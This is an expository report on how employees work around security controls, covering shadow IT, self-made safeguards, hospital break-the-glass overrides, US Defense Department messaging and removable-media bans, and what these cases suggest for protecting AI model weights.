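After these steps, the investigator will usually have accounts that disagree. The disagreements often show where to look next.

| Finding | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs show frequent copying that nobody mentions | Staff think it is normal or fear admitting it | Ask someone to demonstrate the task |
| Staff describe a workaround that the logs do not show | It happens on systems the company does not log | Trace every system the task passes through |
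| An anonymous survey reveals more than the interviews | Staff do not trust the interviewer | Change who interviews and who keeps the notes |
| Security prompts and completed experiments both decline | Staff are avoiding the task | Ask which experiments they have dropped |

Agreement between sources is most convincing when they could not be wrong for the same reason. If a researcher has forgotten a copy, an interview and a questionnaire may both miss it, but a log of file transfers would show it. Before changing a control, the investigator should be able to name the task that leads to the workaround, estimate how often staff use it and say what they would need in order to stop.

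### Whether published findings can stand in for a company's own

Relying on published research instead of investigating a company's own workarounds would be risky, because researchers in this field have rarely repeated one another's studies. In *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) searched 13 conferences and workshops for replications of user studies published between 2016 and 2025. Of the 1,232 papers their search returned, they identified only 24 as replications, eight of which shared an author with the original study.

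None of the 24 studies was an exact repetition. In 19, the researchers changed the setting or the people studied, and in 19 they changed the method (14 changed both). Mack and colleagues counted any change, however small, so some of these studies were probably close to the originals. But when a replication with different people and questions produces a different result, readers can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or does not apply to the new group.

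A 2015 comparison of what security experts and non-experts say they do to protect themselves has two follow-ups, published in 2019 and 2025. The list of replicated originals does not include the workplace research on workarounds, namely "Users Are Not the Enemy", the compliance-budget interviews, the energy-company study and the shadow-security study. The search could have missed replications that were published elsewhere or did not use the usual terms.

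The workplace studies agree on several points, including that staff share passwords when getting proper access takes too long. But the studies relied heavily on interviews, and some researchers worked on several of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than independent replication would be. The energy company's figures give an AI company good reason to check whether its own staff share access, but it can't use them to estimate how many do.

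## Responding to unapproved tools and self-made safeguards

A company that investigates its own workarounds will probably find *shadow IT*, the security term for tools and services that staff use for work without the organisation's approval, such as a file-sharing account or a team chat group. It may also find *shadow security*, which is Kirlappos and colleagues' name for safeguards that staff devise when the official ones do not fit their work. If a researcher sets up a side server without permission and encrypts the disk herself, the server involves both, and the company has to judge her encryption as well as her need for the server.

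### How an unapproved tool takes hold

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to compare two training runs side by side, but the approved software can't do it and a security review of new software takes three weeks. He installs a free program that does the job in ten minutes, planning to remove it on Friday. By then, two colleagues have asked how he made his charts. A month later, the team's guide for new starters recommends the program, and hardly anyone remembers that it was never approved.

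Most of these steps appear in *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 450 employees of a large professional services firm in the Netherlands and interviewed 32. Ten interviewees used unapproved tools because the approved ones lacked a function they needed. Eight mentioned habit, and four said a client's project required the tool.

The firm's staff could submit a program for approval through an online service desk, which checked matters such as its licence and vendor, but they seldom did. One interviewee did not know who the IT department was and described a request as a "negotiation you need to win", because a refusal could make a client's project impossible. A faster review might not have persuaded this person to apply, since they could keep using the tool without asking, and a refusal would force them to give it up or knowingly defy the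 decision.

Colleagues then pass the habit on. One employee in the 2014 shadow-security study recalled that the "first trick" anyone taught them was how to get blocked attachments through the company's email filter.

Ignorance explains some shadow IT, but probably not most of it. Of the 32 people that van Acken and colleagues interviewed, 17 did not know the relevant policy, but 23 named data leaks as a risk of shadow IT. The study provides little evidence about engineers, because most participants worked directly with clients and nobody from the IT department agreed to an interview. Engineers can write their own tools as well as install other people's, so they may well have more shadow IT than consultants do.

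The survey took place in spring 2023, too early to show how many employees now use unapproved AI tools. These tools are likely to spread even more easily than installed software. The Dutch firm's computers displayed a prompt for a reason whenever someone installed outside software, but a chatbot in a browser needs no installation and would not trigger that prompt. A company measuring use among its own staff also has to separate work use from personal use, which the US Defense Department found difficult with messaging apps.

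### Messaging apps at the US Defense Department

In March 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review after press reports that the Secretary of Defense had used Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app, for official business. The DoD Office of Inspector General covered that incident in one report and the wider problem in another, *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), which draws on seven earlier reports published between 2021 and 2024.

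Department policy forbids staff from using outside messaging services for nonpublic information, even services that appear secure. Staff may use them only when there is an emergency or other critical need, official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and the use benefits a government mission. Since 2015 the department has issued at least ten policies and memorandums on messaging, records and protecting information.

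Several of the earlier reports describe staff who lacked a workable official tool. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, some parts of the department had not fully tested whether their systems could support mass remote working, and some staff used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones. A 2022 report on five regional commands found that official tools did not meet all their needs and that foreign partners had trouble using the department's systems. In Romania, Air Force personnel who managed deliveries of military equipment to Ukraine sent official information over public networks from personal devices. Their command had given them neither the equipment to use approved channels nor clear guidance on what was classified.

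A 2021 investigation found that the director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology unit, had used an unauthorised app for official information and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates told investigators of a perception that people used it to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules. That doesn't prove the motive, but if staff choose an app because it leaves no official record, a better official app will not persuade them to switch.

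The published, partly redacted version of the 2025 report gives only one reason from the staff's point of view, that some thought the apps looked secure. The other causes are mostly the inspectors' own findings, so the report is better evidence of what the department failed to provide than of what its staff were thinking.

The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the chief information officer take four steps:

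- provide official tools that are easy to use, work on mobile devices and can reach foreign partners;
- train senior leaders and test what they have learned;
- define who may grant a waiver from the messaging ban, and on what grounds;
- cover the risks of outside messaging services in the annual cyber training.

The official performing the chief information officer's duties accepted the first three at least in part. She acknowledged that current tools did not fully meet the commands' need to exchange unclassified messages with coalition partners, and that the department's own documents had caused confusion about waivers. She rejected the fourth because another required course already covered the subject.

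The department's intelligence and security office argued that the problem was compliance rather than awareness, because 96% of the components that responded to a survey said their leaders and staff knew the risk and had training in it. This is weak evidence, because security representatives answered for everyone else. The inspectors replied that existing training was insufficient, since staff did not consistently comply. But noncompliance doesn't show that training was insufficient, because staff who understood the risk but had no usable alternative would also fail to comply.

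The two offices also disagreed about whether anyone could measure the problem. The inspectors wanted a department-wide estimate of how many people used outside services for official business. The intelligence and security office replied that staff may install these apps on government phones for personal use, so finding one doesn't show that it was used for official business, and reading the messages would raise legal and privacy problems. It also doubted that a staff survey would be approved or produce useful results. It offered instead to ask leaders, tentatively in 2027, whether they knew of such use, and to tell them not to ask their staff directly.

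Randomised response would partly answer this objection, and a department this large could survey enough people to get a precise estimate. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error in the earlier example would fall from 14 percentage points to about two. In September 2025, 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports were still open.

### Safeguards that employees devise for themselves

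The Defense Department's reports mostly describe staff who broke a rule, with little about whether they tried to limit the risk. Kirlappos and colleagues examined this in a 2014 study, interviewing 118 US and UK employees of one multinational company for about 50 minutes each. All 118 showed they understood the importance of the information they handled, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

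When an official safeguard did not fit, many employees made a substitute. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and took some care to protect the paper. Twelve kept copies of active files on their own computers because the remote connection was unreliable. Thirteen mentioned borrowed accounts. One newcomer waited about four months for his own access, which arrived just as he was due to leave. Another employee carried two laptops because the locked one could not do all the work. The researchers warned that someone in that position may eventually travel with only the less restricted machine.

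Managers largely decided what security meant in practice. Fifty-seven employees said they came to understand security by talking with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said their manager controlled access to data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one described using personal judgement to set the team's rules. Rules therefore differed between teams. Team habits could also improve security. One employee learned to lock the screen because a teammate would otherwise turn the display upside down.

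A survey at the same company suggests that security staff hear about strangers sooner than about colleagues, so they may not hear about these habits. In his 2016 doctoral thesis, Kirlappos reports that 877 employees were asked how they would respond to a colleague who behaved oddly after confidential records went missing. Of these, 66% said they would speak to the department manager and 32% said they would call a conduct helpline. When the scenario was a suspicious van outside the gates, 84% of 347 respondents said they would go straight to security. Respondents could only choose from a fixed list of answers.

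Some employees had stopped expecting an answer when they reported a problem. Eight told Kirlappos and colleagues that their reports seemed to go unnoticed, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve security. One employee objected when a contractor received a laptop that still held a director's files, but felt that nobody listened. Eight people out of 118 are too few to show that the company usually ignored reports, but each of them had tried the official route, so they are the people a security team should be most careful not to discourage.

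In *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2015) found further examples of shadow security through interviews in a different organisation. They argued that an employer can turn such practices into official safeguards that are effective and do not slow people down.

The thesis describes 82 interviews in a second company, probably the same one. Sixty-seven employees said they devised their own security solutions. Sixty-four shared files by email or through outside services because setting up team access on the official system was difficult. But 43 said that quick access to systems reduced the need to share passwords, which supports the view that friction causes at least some workarounds.

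Neither set of interviews can show how common shadow security is. In the first company, participants responded to a newsletter, and the security chief encouraged them to take part. The researchers interviewed the earliest volunteers and paid them the equivalent of $40. People who care about security may have been more likely to volunteer, which would inflate the count of 108 who said they protected information, but people with complaints about security may have been more likely to volunteer too. Kirlappos acknowledges that selection bias can make a problem look more or less important than it is, and says he did not aim to generalise statistically.

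Counts such as the 13 mentions of borrowed accounts could also be well below the true numbers, because interviewers asked about policies and experiences but did not encourage people to admit breaking rules. The second study is only a partial check on the first, because the same research group asked very similar questions. The 2014 paper reused interviews from which the group had already derived its three causes of non-compliance, so it does not independently confirm them.

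### When a self-made safeguard is weaker than it looks

A self-made safeguard usually stops the threat its maker had in mind but can fail against threats the maker did not consider. The first three practices in the table come from employees at the two companies, and the fourth comes from the Defense Department. The last column lists weaknesses that a security reviewer should look for.

| Practice | What its maker expects | What remains exposed |
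|---|---|---|
| Lending a contractor an account, then changing the password | The contractor's access ends | The contractor keeps anything already copied, and the logs show the wrong person |
| Sharing files through an outside service, with access for colleagues only | Only the team can read them | One stolen account opens the folder, and the company cannot remove people who leave |
| Carrying a notebook of passwords everywhere | Nobody else sees it | Losing it exposes every account at once |
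| Using an encrypted messaging app | Outsiders cannot read the messages | Anyone holding an unlocked phone can, and the employer may have no record |

An encrypted side server has similar gaps. The encryption may protect the checkpoints if a thief takes the disk, but the researcher has to unlock them to use them, so an attacker who takes over her account while she is working can probably read them too. The security team doesn't know the copies exist, so it can't watch for unusual access or delete them when she changes jobs.

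Kirlappos and colleagues call this a false sense of security. It can be worse than having no safeguard, because a researcher who trusts her encryption may keep more checkpoints on the server, for longer. To test a safeguard, the security team can ask her what attack it is meant to stop, then discuss with her what would happen if a password were stolen, a device were lost or a colleague left. This is also less likely to offend her than telling her that her precautions are useless, since they may work against the threat she had in mind.

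### Block, tolerate, approve or replace

**Blocking** is the right first move when a tool exposes something the company cannot get back, because no other response works as quickly. If a researcher has put a late checkpoint on an outside file-sharing service, the security team should cut off access at once and ask why afterwards.

A block can also push the activity out of sight. One employee told van Acken and colleagues that someone who needs a blocked website will use a phone or another browser, because "people will find a way". A sign of this is that a tool disappears from the logs while the team keeps producing the same work. The Defense Department's experience is only limited evidence about blocking, because its own auditors found in 2023 that some components still let staff download unauthorised apps from public app stores. Its ten years of reminders are evidence against relying on a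 written ban with little enforcement and, for some staff, no good alternative.

**Tolerating** a tool is reasonable if the tool touches nothing sensitive, or for a short time while the company finds out why people need it. This takes little effort and keeps the activity visible to the security team. The Dutch firm did something similar, letting employees install software beyond the standard list if they gave a reason, and regularly comparing what they used with a list of blocked programs. If someone read the reasons, they could also show which functions the official tools lacked.

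Tolerating an unapproved tool has failed once people start to use it for more sensitive work, or newcomers learn it as normal practice. Tolerance is riskier still when only a team manager knows about the tool. Kirlappos and colleagues found line managers complicit in shadow security because they, like their staff, valued productivity more than security. A manager who quietly allows a side server accepts a risk for the whole company, probably without knowing how large it is. A security team that tolerates a tool should write down what data people may put in it, who is responsible for it and when the permission ends.

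**Approving** the tool makes sense when it is sound and lacks only permission. Staff keep a tool they already know, and the company can move them to managed accounts, which let it keep records and remove access when people leave. The main drawback is the work of reviewing the tool. In 2023 the Defense Department's auditors recommended publishing a clear list of approved apps that staff could easily find on their mobile devices. They also wanted the request form for new apps to include a question about whether the app was for official business, so that the department would manage any that were.

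An approval process can fail without anyone noticing, because a lack of requests looks like good compliance. If few requests arrive but new tools appear in the logs every month, staff are avoiding the process. A company could make asking less risky by promising to offer a workable alternative with every refusal, or at least to name someone who will help find one. That would address the Dutch interviewee's fear of losing both the negotiation and the project.

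**Replacing** the tool is usually the most expensive choice, but it may be the only good one when the need is real and the tool is unsafe. Auditors recommended communications equipment that would let the team in Romania work within policy. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists this recommendation as closed, meaning it verified the corrective action, but the closure does not show that everyone stopped using their own phones.

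A replacement that covers only part of the work can lead staff to other workarounds. The second company in Kirlappos's thesis gave its employees a password manager, and 38 of the 82 interviewees said it reduced the need to write passwords down. But 52 said it did not work with every system, so they recorded the remaining passwords themselves. The company also provided a good remote connection but too little network storage, so staff kept files on laptops and personal drives. Before withdrawing a tool, a designer should therefore try the replacement on every task the old tool served.

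A company may need several of these responses for a single tool. For the fictional researcher's side server and its two checkpoints, the security team could block outside connections and new copies on the first day, then tolerate the existing copies for two weeks while closely monitoring them and how her group uses them. If the team learns that the group keeps the copies because its analysis software will not run in the official environment, it could review that software and approve a version that runs there. It should delete the copies only after the group has completed a normal week's work without them.

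## Deciding whether to allow an emergency override

The side server also let the researcher's group work when no approver was awake. Once the server is gone, anyone who needs a checkpoint at two in the morning must wait, find another workaround or use an *emergency override*, which lets a user bypass an access restriction immediately and logs the action for later review. Hospitals call this *break-the-glass*, after the pane on a fire alarm. They need it because clinicians sometimes have to open records that the access rules block, but staff at some hospitals have come to use it routinely.

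### How clinicians get round access controls

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security experts and IT staff. They found workarounds so common that most hospitals did not notice them, and staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice.

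Many of the workarounds involved passwords. Whole hospital units shared one password for a device and taped it to the casing. Clinicians who already had access to the same charts also lent each other passwords. A dishonest colleague can misuse a borrowed login, as when one technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports.

Other workarounds kept sessions open. Clinicians left themselves logged in for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. At one hospital they covered the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing a key on everyone's keyboard. Open sessions can harm patients as well as privacy. Doctors have ordered medicines for the wrong patient because they didn't notice that the screen still showed another patient's record.

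The time spent logging in helps to explain this behaviour. A physician told Koppel and colleagues that a dictation system logged him out after five minutes and that logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. At a minute each, that is nearly 90 logins, or one every nine or ten minutes.

These examples don't show how common the behavior is. Stobert, Barrera and colleagues surveyed 347 Canadian emergency doctors and nurses for *Understanding Cybersecurity Practices in Emergency Departments* (2020) and reported that 53% regularly used a system under someone else's login. But the printed question was only whether respondents *ever* did so, so the figure may include people who did it once. The invitation reached more than 1,500 people, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

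Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, looked for workarounds that persisted more than two years after a Dutch hospital installed a new record system. They held 17 interviews, observed six users, and found 11 workarounds, including shared logins. Most interviewees denied sharing logins, and the researchers never saw it happen, but five members of the support team said it did. One physician could imagine a colleague saying "Just fix it, I'm busy" when asked over the phone to authorise a medicine.

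Boonstra and colleagues give two main reasons why the workarounds persisted. First, doctors are ultimately accountable for their patients and are free to depart from prescribed procedures. Second, the system obstructed some established ways of working, and its supplier did not support the changes that staff needed. Time alone is unlikely to remove either cause.

Some people bypass access controls without a clinical reason. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital €460,000 after more than 80 employees accessed the file of a well-known patient. Boonstra and colleagues mention the case in their discussion of workarounds, but if those employees were only curious, their actions fall outside the narrower definition used here. An override has to give the doctor on the phone access without making it easier for curious employees to open files.

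### The override, step by step

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department tries to open the record of an unconscious patient whom another department normally treats.

1. The system refuses, because her role does not cover that patient.
2. It offers an override and asks for a reason, which she types or picks from a menu.
3. The record opens immediately, without anyone's approval.
4. The system logs her name, the patient, the time and the reason.
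5. A reviewer later checks whether the reason was genuine and questions her if it looks doubtful.

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, which proposes a card that patients carry, describes break-the-glass in much the same way, with a mandatory justification, an automatic log and a later review. The first four steps may take less than a minute. They would not stop a snooper willing to lie about the reason, so protection against misuse depends mostly on the fifth step, or on people's fear of it.

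An override still has a clear advantage over a borrowed password because the log shows who opened the record. That advantage disappears if the doctor is working in a colleague's open session, so a hospital has to fix slow sign-in before it can rely on its override log.

### How often staff use it

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital that relied heavily on an override. They concluded that staff used it too often and too widely for it to be an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded figures, apparently from the same study: about 45% of users had authorised their own access, and they had opened about half of 100,000 patient records that way.

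Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave came from a fixed menu or said little. But where staff had written something informative, Røstad and Edsberg could begin to work out what access those staff should already have had.

Roles that are slightly too narrow can produce many overrides. Suppose 1,250 clinicians each open 40 records a shift and work 20 shifts a month, for a total of a million records a month. If their roles cover 95% of the records they need, the other 5% leads to 50,000 overrides a month. Raising coverage to 99.5% would reduce that to 5,000.

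Hospitals struggle to reach such coverage because the work keeps changing. Koppel and colleagues point out that trainee doctors move to a new service every 30 days and may then have to advise on a former patient whose record they can no longer open. An infectious-disease specialist who also sits on the committee that oversees medication errors needs the pharmacy system too. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, concludes that access should follow the process of caring for a patient. A referral could automatically give the new doctor access.

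When overrides are frequent, people also pay less attention to the prompt, because it is nearly always safe to approve. This is called *habituation*. A nurse at the Dutch hospital said of its constant allergy warnings that eventually "you don't even read what the pop-up says". A doctor who overrides twice a shift will probably put much less thought into the twentieth reason than the first.

Australia's national system of online health summaries, My Health Record, had a different problem, which was that staff usually used the emergency function when there was no restriction to override. Any registered organisation involved in a patient's care can see the patient's record unless the patient restricts access. The Australian National Audit Office found that monthly use of the emergency function rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. This was only about 0.1% of all access to the system,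 but the patient had set a restriction in just 8.2% of the emergency cases.

The auditors suggested more training. A simpler remedy might be to show the override only after the system has refused access, so that nobody can choose it by mistake. Neither measure would have helped much at the hospital that Røstad and Edsberg studied, where the problem was that the rules did not fit the work.

The national agency that runs My Health Record asked for a written explanation of every emergency access. Some organisations never replied, and some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law. At the time of the audit, the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

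That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later examined the function itself. *Handling of personal information: emergency access in the My Health Record system* (OAIC, 2024) reports 6,557 uses in 2022, or about 546 a month. The OAIC surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that, according to the national log, had used the function that year. Of the 222 that answered when asked whether they had used it, 145 said they had not.

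Fewer than 13% of respondents checked their access logs. Of the 89 with a written policy on recording emergency access, almost half kept no such records. Only 5% gave only unauthorised reasons for using the function, which the OAIC took as a sign that misuse was limited. But it warned that misuse may be underreported, because an organisation that doesn't know it used an override can't report why. Sixty-five respondents said they used the function when the patient had consented, which may be lawful but isn't emergency use.

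### The chance that a reviewer sees a misuse

Sweden requires all care providers to follow up their access logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from its privacy regulator, IMY. In a large hospital, even a diligent review may cover very little. If staff make 50,000 overrides a month and reviewers check 200 of them at random, the chance that they see any particular misuse is

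*200 / 50,000 = 0.4%*

An employee who uses the override to snoop once a week for a year has about a 19% chance of having at least one of those 52 overrides reviewed. The chance reaches 50% only after 173 misuses. If one is reviewed, the reviewer still has to recognise the misuse from a reason such as "patient care".

Adding reviewers would help only slowly. At ten minutes each, 200 reviews take about 33 hours a month. Reviewing all 50,000 would take more than 8,300 hours, the work of about 52 full-time employees. The table uses invented inputs to show what other changes could achieve with the same 200 reviews.

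| Arrangement | Overrides a month | Chance that reviewers see a given misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| Roles that cover 99.5% of needs, random review | 5,000 | 4% |
| Overrides rare enough to review them all | 200 | 100% |
| Software ranking that puts a fifth of misuses in the top 200 | 50,000 | 20% |

Better roles improve the odds tenfold, but wider roles can hide snooping. If a hospital lets every doctor open every record, nobody needs an override, so snoopers no longer appear in the override log. Wider access should therefore depend on evidence of a need, such as a referral, and reviewers should sample ordinary access too.

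**Narrower triggers** can reduce overrides without widening anyone's role. In hospitals, for example, the override on a medicine cabinet lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides and links them to confusion about what the rules allow and to inconveniences such as queues. One suggestion is to require a medical indication for each override, which would also show managers why nurses needed it. Writing prescriptions on time would remove some of the need for overrides.

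*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) also proposes narrowing what the override releases. Its system would look for verified evidence of an emergency and open only the smallest set of relevant records. A doctor treating a suspected allergic reaction might see allergies and current medicines but not psychiatric notes. This would limit the harm from undetected misuse, but the system could misjudge the emergency and withhold a record the doctor needs.

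**Automated ranking** changes which overrides people review without changing how many occur. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), which uses the University of Michigan's patient record system as an example, proposes attaching a short explanation to each logged access. If software can match some accesses to appointments, reviewers can spend their time on the ones with no obvious explanation. The paper also proposes letting patients see who accessed their records and report anything suspicious, since a patient may well recognise a neighbour's name when a hospital reviewer would not.

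Ranking can flag legitimate access, such as when a doctor is consulted in a corridor and there is no appointment to match. It can also miss a doctor who has an appointment but reads information she has no reason to see. Software that learns from past behaviour also needs an accurate baseline of normal use, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework* warns that an inaccurate one makes detection worse. If staff open half the records by override, the baseline probably includes some of the misuse that the software should find.

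### Badges and faster sign-in

Badge sign-on addresses the open sessions and borrowed logins. A clinician taps a card on a reader to sign in and taps again to lock the screen. If a tap took five seconds, the physician with 90 logins a day would spend 7.5 minutes on them instead of 90 minutes.

It is much less clear whether badges reduce login sharing in practice, and good before-and-after figures are hard to find. In the Canadian survey, 34% of respondents reported tap cards in their department and 24% reported swipe cards. But Stobert and colleagues asked about cards and shared logins only once and did not report sharing separately for card users, so their results can't show whether the cards reduced it.

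They also describe an earlier study of single sign-on, in which one login opens several systems. Hospital staff were used to getting round authentication, and they needed extensive training to become as productive as before. An assessment in the first month might therefore make a good system look like a failure. A hospital should count logins, login times and sessions left open before the change and again several months after it.

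Employees in Kirlappos's thesis shared passwords less when access was quick, which offers some indirect support for badges. But a badge can't grant a missing permission. A trainee doctor whose role doesn't allow access to a former patient's records would sign in faster and still be refused.

### Where research staff differ

A hospital grants emergency access to records first and reviews it later, because a patient may die while a doctor waits for approval. A wrongful override can do serious harm, but usually only to one person's privacy. With model weights, the balance is nearly reversed. Most experiments can wait until morning, but one override could expose an entire model, and reviewing the override afterward cannot recover a stolen copy.

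The closest equivalent to a medical emergency may be a large training run that fails overnight. If the idle computers cost $50,000 an hour and the only approver will be asleep for another four hours, waiting costs $200,000. Using the earlier placeholder of $300 million for the cost of a theft, an override would be worth using only if it added less than a 1 in 1,500 chance of theft, before counting harm to the public. If an approver on night duty answers within 15 minutes, waiting costs $12,500 and the limit falls to 1 in 24,000. Paying someone to be on call looks like much better value than letting engineers approve their own overrides.

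*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a position paper on access to sensitive data, recommends something similar for service outages and security incidents. It objects to *standing access*, permission that stays in force even when no one is using it, because an attacker who takes over such an account gets the emergency powers too. The emergency accounts it proposes can only request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and the security team is alerted immediately. Slow approval would be dangerous in an emergency department, so this design suits a laboratory better, provided that someone is available to approve requests at night.

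Many emergencies at an AI company don't require anyone to read the weights. An automated service can restart a failed run from the last checkpoint without giving the engineer a copy. An engineer dealing with a compromised account needs the power to shut it off. If a deployed model is causing harm, the company can usually withdraw it first and examine it later. The company could give the engineer on duty an immediate override for these actions and still require a second person for reading or copying weights.

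Refusing every override without offering an alternative would be a mistake, because researchers who can't get an answer at night have the same reason as clinicians to prepare a workaround in advance. They might keep a session open or save a spare checkpoint before going home. A company could check for this by seeing whether staff make more copies on evenings when no approver is available that night.

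A laboratory can also review every emergency request the next day, which a large hospital cannot. If 100 researchers each make one request a month and each review takes ten minutes, the reviewer will spend less than 17 hours a month on them. The reviewer should check whether the stated reason was true and ask what the researcher needed. When the same task comes up for a third time, the company should change the ordinary permissions to allow it or, if the need is temporary, grant a formal waiver with an end date.

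## Isolating a network and banning removable media

A second approver can refuse a bad request but offers little protection against an intruder who has taken over the approval system. The strictest response is an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. RAND permits three ways of working with weights at its third level, one of which relies on this kind of isolation. The US military has run a large isolated network since the mid-1990s, and twice in just over two years it had to restrict how its staff carried data on and off that network.

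### What an air gap stops and what still has to cross it

An attack that began in 2019 on customers of the software company SolarWinds shows what isolation can prevent. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes an account of it by Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on protecting weights. The attackers hid a back door in the company's software updates, and 18,000 organisations downloaded it. The attackers then installed malicious software in more than 200 of these organisations, where it waited about two weeks before contacting outside servers for instructions. On an isolated network, an update could still have brought in the back door, but the malicious software could not have contacted those servers or sent them any documents.

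People on an isolated network still need things from outside. The fictional researcher would need security updates, new versions of her analysis software and fresh data, and she would want to take her results out. If staff carry these on discs or thumb drives, an attacker who can't reach the network can try to infect the discs or drives. Nevo describes attackers leaving USB sticks in car parks for employees to find. He also mentions a $180 USB cable that hides a wireless device. Plugging one in would defeat the air gap, which is a good reason to keep outside electronics away from the machines.

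### The 2008 infection and the first ban

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found a malicious program on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information. Someone in Afghanistan had probably used a thumb drive in an infected computer at an internet café, then plugged it into a classified machine, according to the Washington Post article *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011). The program copied itself onto every drive that staff later used in that machine, and those drives infected other machines.

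The program needed instructions from an outside computer to steal files, and the analysts noticed it because it kept trying to contact that computer. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence emerged that it had succeeded or that any secret documents had reached an enemy. Although the program had got onto the isolated network, the air gap may well have stopped it from sending documents out.

In November 2008 the military banned thumb drives throughout the Defense Department. Many officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports after operations.

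Turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a drive might have stopped the infection. This would have caused much less friction than a ban, although it would still have let people copy files onto a drive. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* notes that the program was a variant of a worm that a security firm had rated "very low" risk.

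The military relaxed the ban in February 2010. Under the conditions listed in *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010), staff could use only government-owned drives, only for essential operations and only with approval. The department could also audit randomly chosen users. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq had priority and received kits for scanning and filtering the drives. The Army kept its own ban until it could meet the conditions.

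Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, who helped oversee the change, expected some units not to go back to drives because people had "trained themselves" to manage without them. If so, part of the friction was temporary. But Mauney did not say how these people now moved their data, and some may have switched to CDs.

### The 2010 leaks and the second ban

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, used CDs to copy the classified documents that WikiLeaks began to publish in July 2010. This was a deliberate leak, not a workaround, but it relied on removable media that the military had allowed for ordinary work. Thomas Ferguson, a senior defence intelligence official, explained that decision at a March 2011 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012). Many agencies in the United States had closed off their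 computers' media ports years earlier, but commanders in the war zones wanted staff to move information quickly between US and allied systems, so the military "took a risk" and left the ports open there.

The department had also begun to install software to control and monitor removable media. At the time of the leak, the software covered about 40% of the systems in the continental United States. It was not available in the war zones, where the mixture of systems made it hard to install. Senator Susan Collins complained that more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months had gone unnoticed.

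On 3 December 2010 the Air Force ordered its personnel to stop using any removable media on SIPRNet, and the other services received similar orders. The Air Force acknowledged in its order that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks" (UPI, 2010). It also acknowledged that the ban could delay missions, according to SlashGear's *US Military Force Removable Media Lock-Down To Prevent WikiLeaks Sequel*, but threatened anyone who disobeyed with a court martial.

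The ban soon had large exemptions. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that the department had disabled writing to removable media on all but "about 12%" of SIPRNet machines, which kept the capability for operational reasons. They called these machines "few". The department had 400,000 to 500,000 SIPRNet users, so if each user had one machine, 12% would be 48,000 to 60,000 machines. The true number could be much lower if many people shared machines.

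Most of the exempt machines were in areas where forces were deployed, where both the need to move data and the earlier failure to control it were greatest. Takai and Ferguson said these machines were under strict controls, such as shared terminals where each transfer required two people. They gave no date for ending the exemptions.

### What inspectors found later

The department's rules have changed little since. A June 2026 checklist in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) still requires SIPRNet machines to have writing to removable media turned off by default. Only people a senior official has approved may transfer data, and they must follow written procedures. The only exception is for urgent, short-term operations without fixed facilities.

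Inspectors have repeatedly found that staff did not follow rules of this kind, including at the NSA. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013, the agency tried to cut the number of *data transfer agents*, the people it authorises to move data on removable media. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps* (2016) found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of agents, according to Government Executive (2017). C4ISRNET (2017) adds that the agency could not say exactly how many people could transfer data, because the spreadsheets that listed them had become corrupted.

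The same auditors listed two-person access to data centres among the measures the NSA had put in place. Two years later, the agency's own inspector general found that it had not implemented two-person access properly and that staff did not properly scan removable media for viruses, as Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports. Defense One (2019) describes both problems again. An agency can apparently install a control and pass one audit without its staff using the control reliably.

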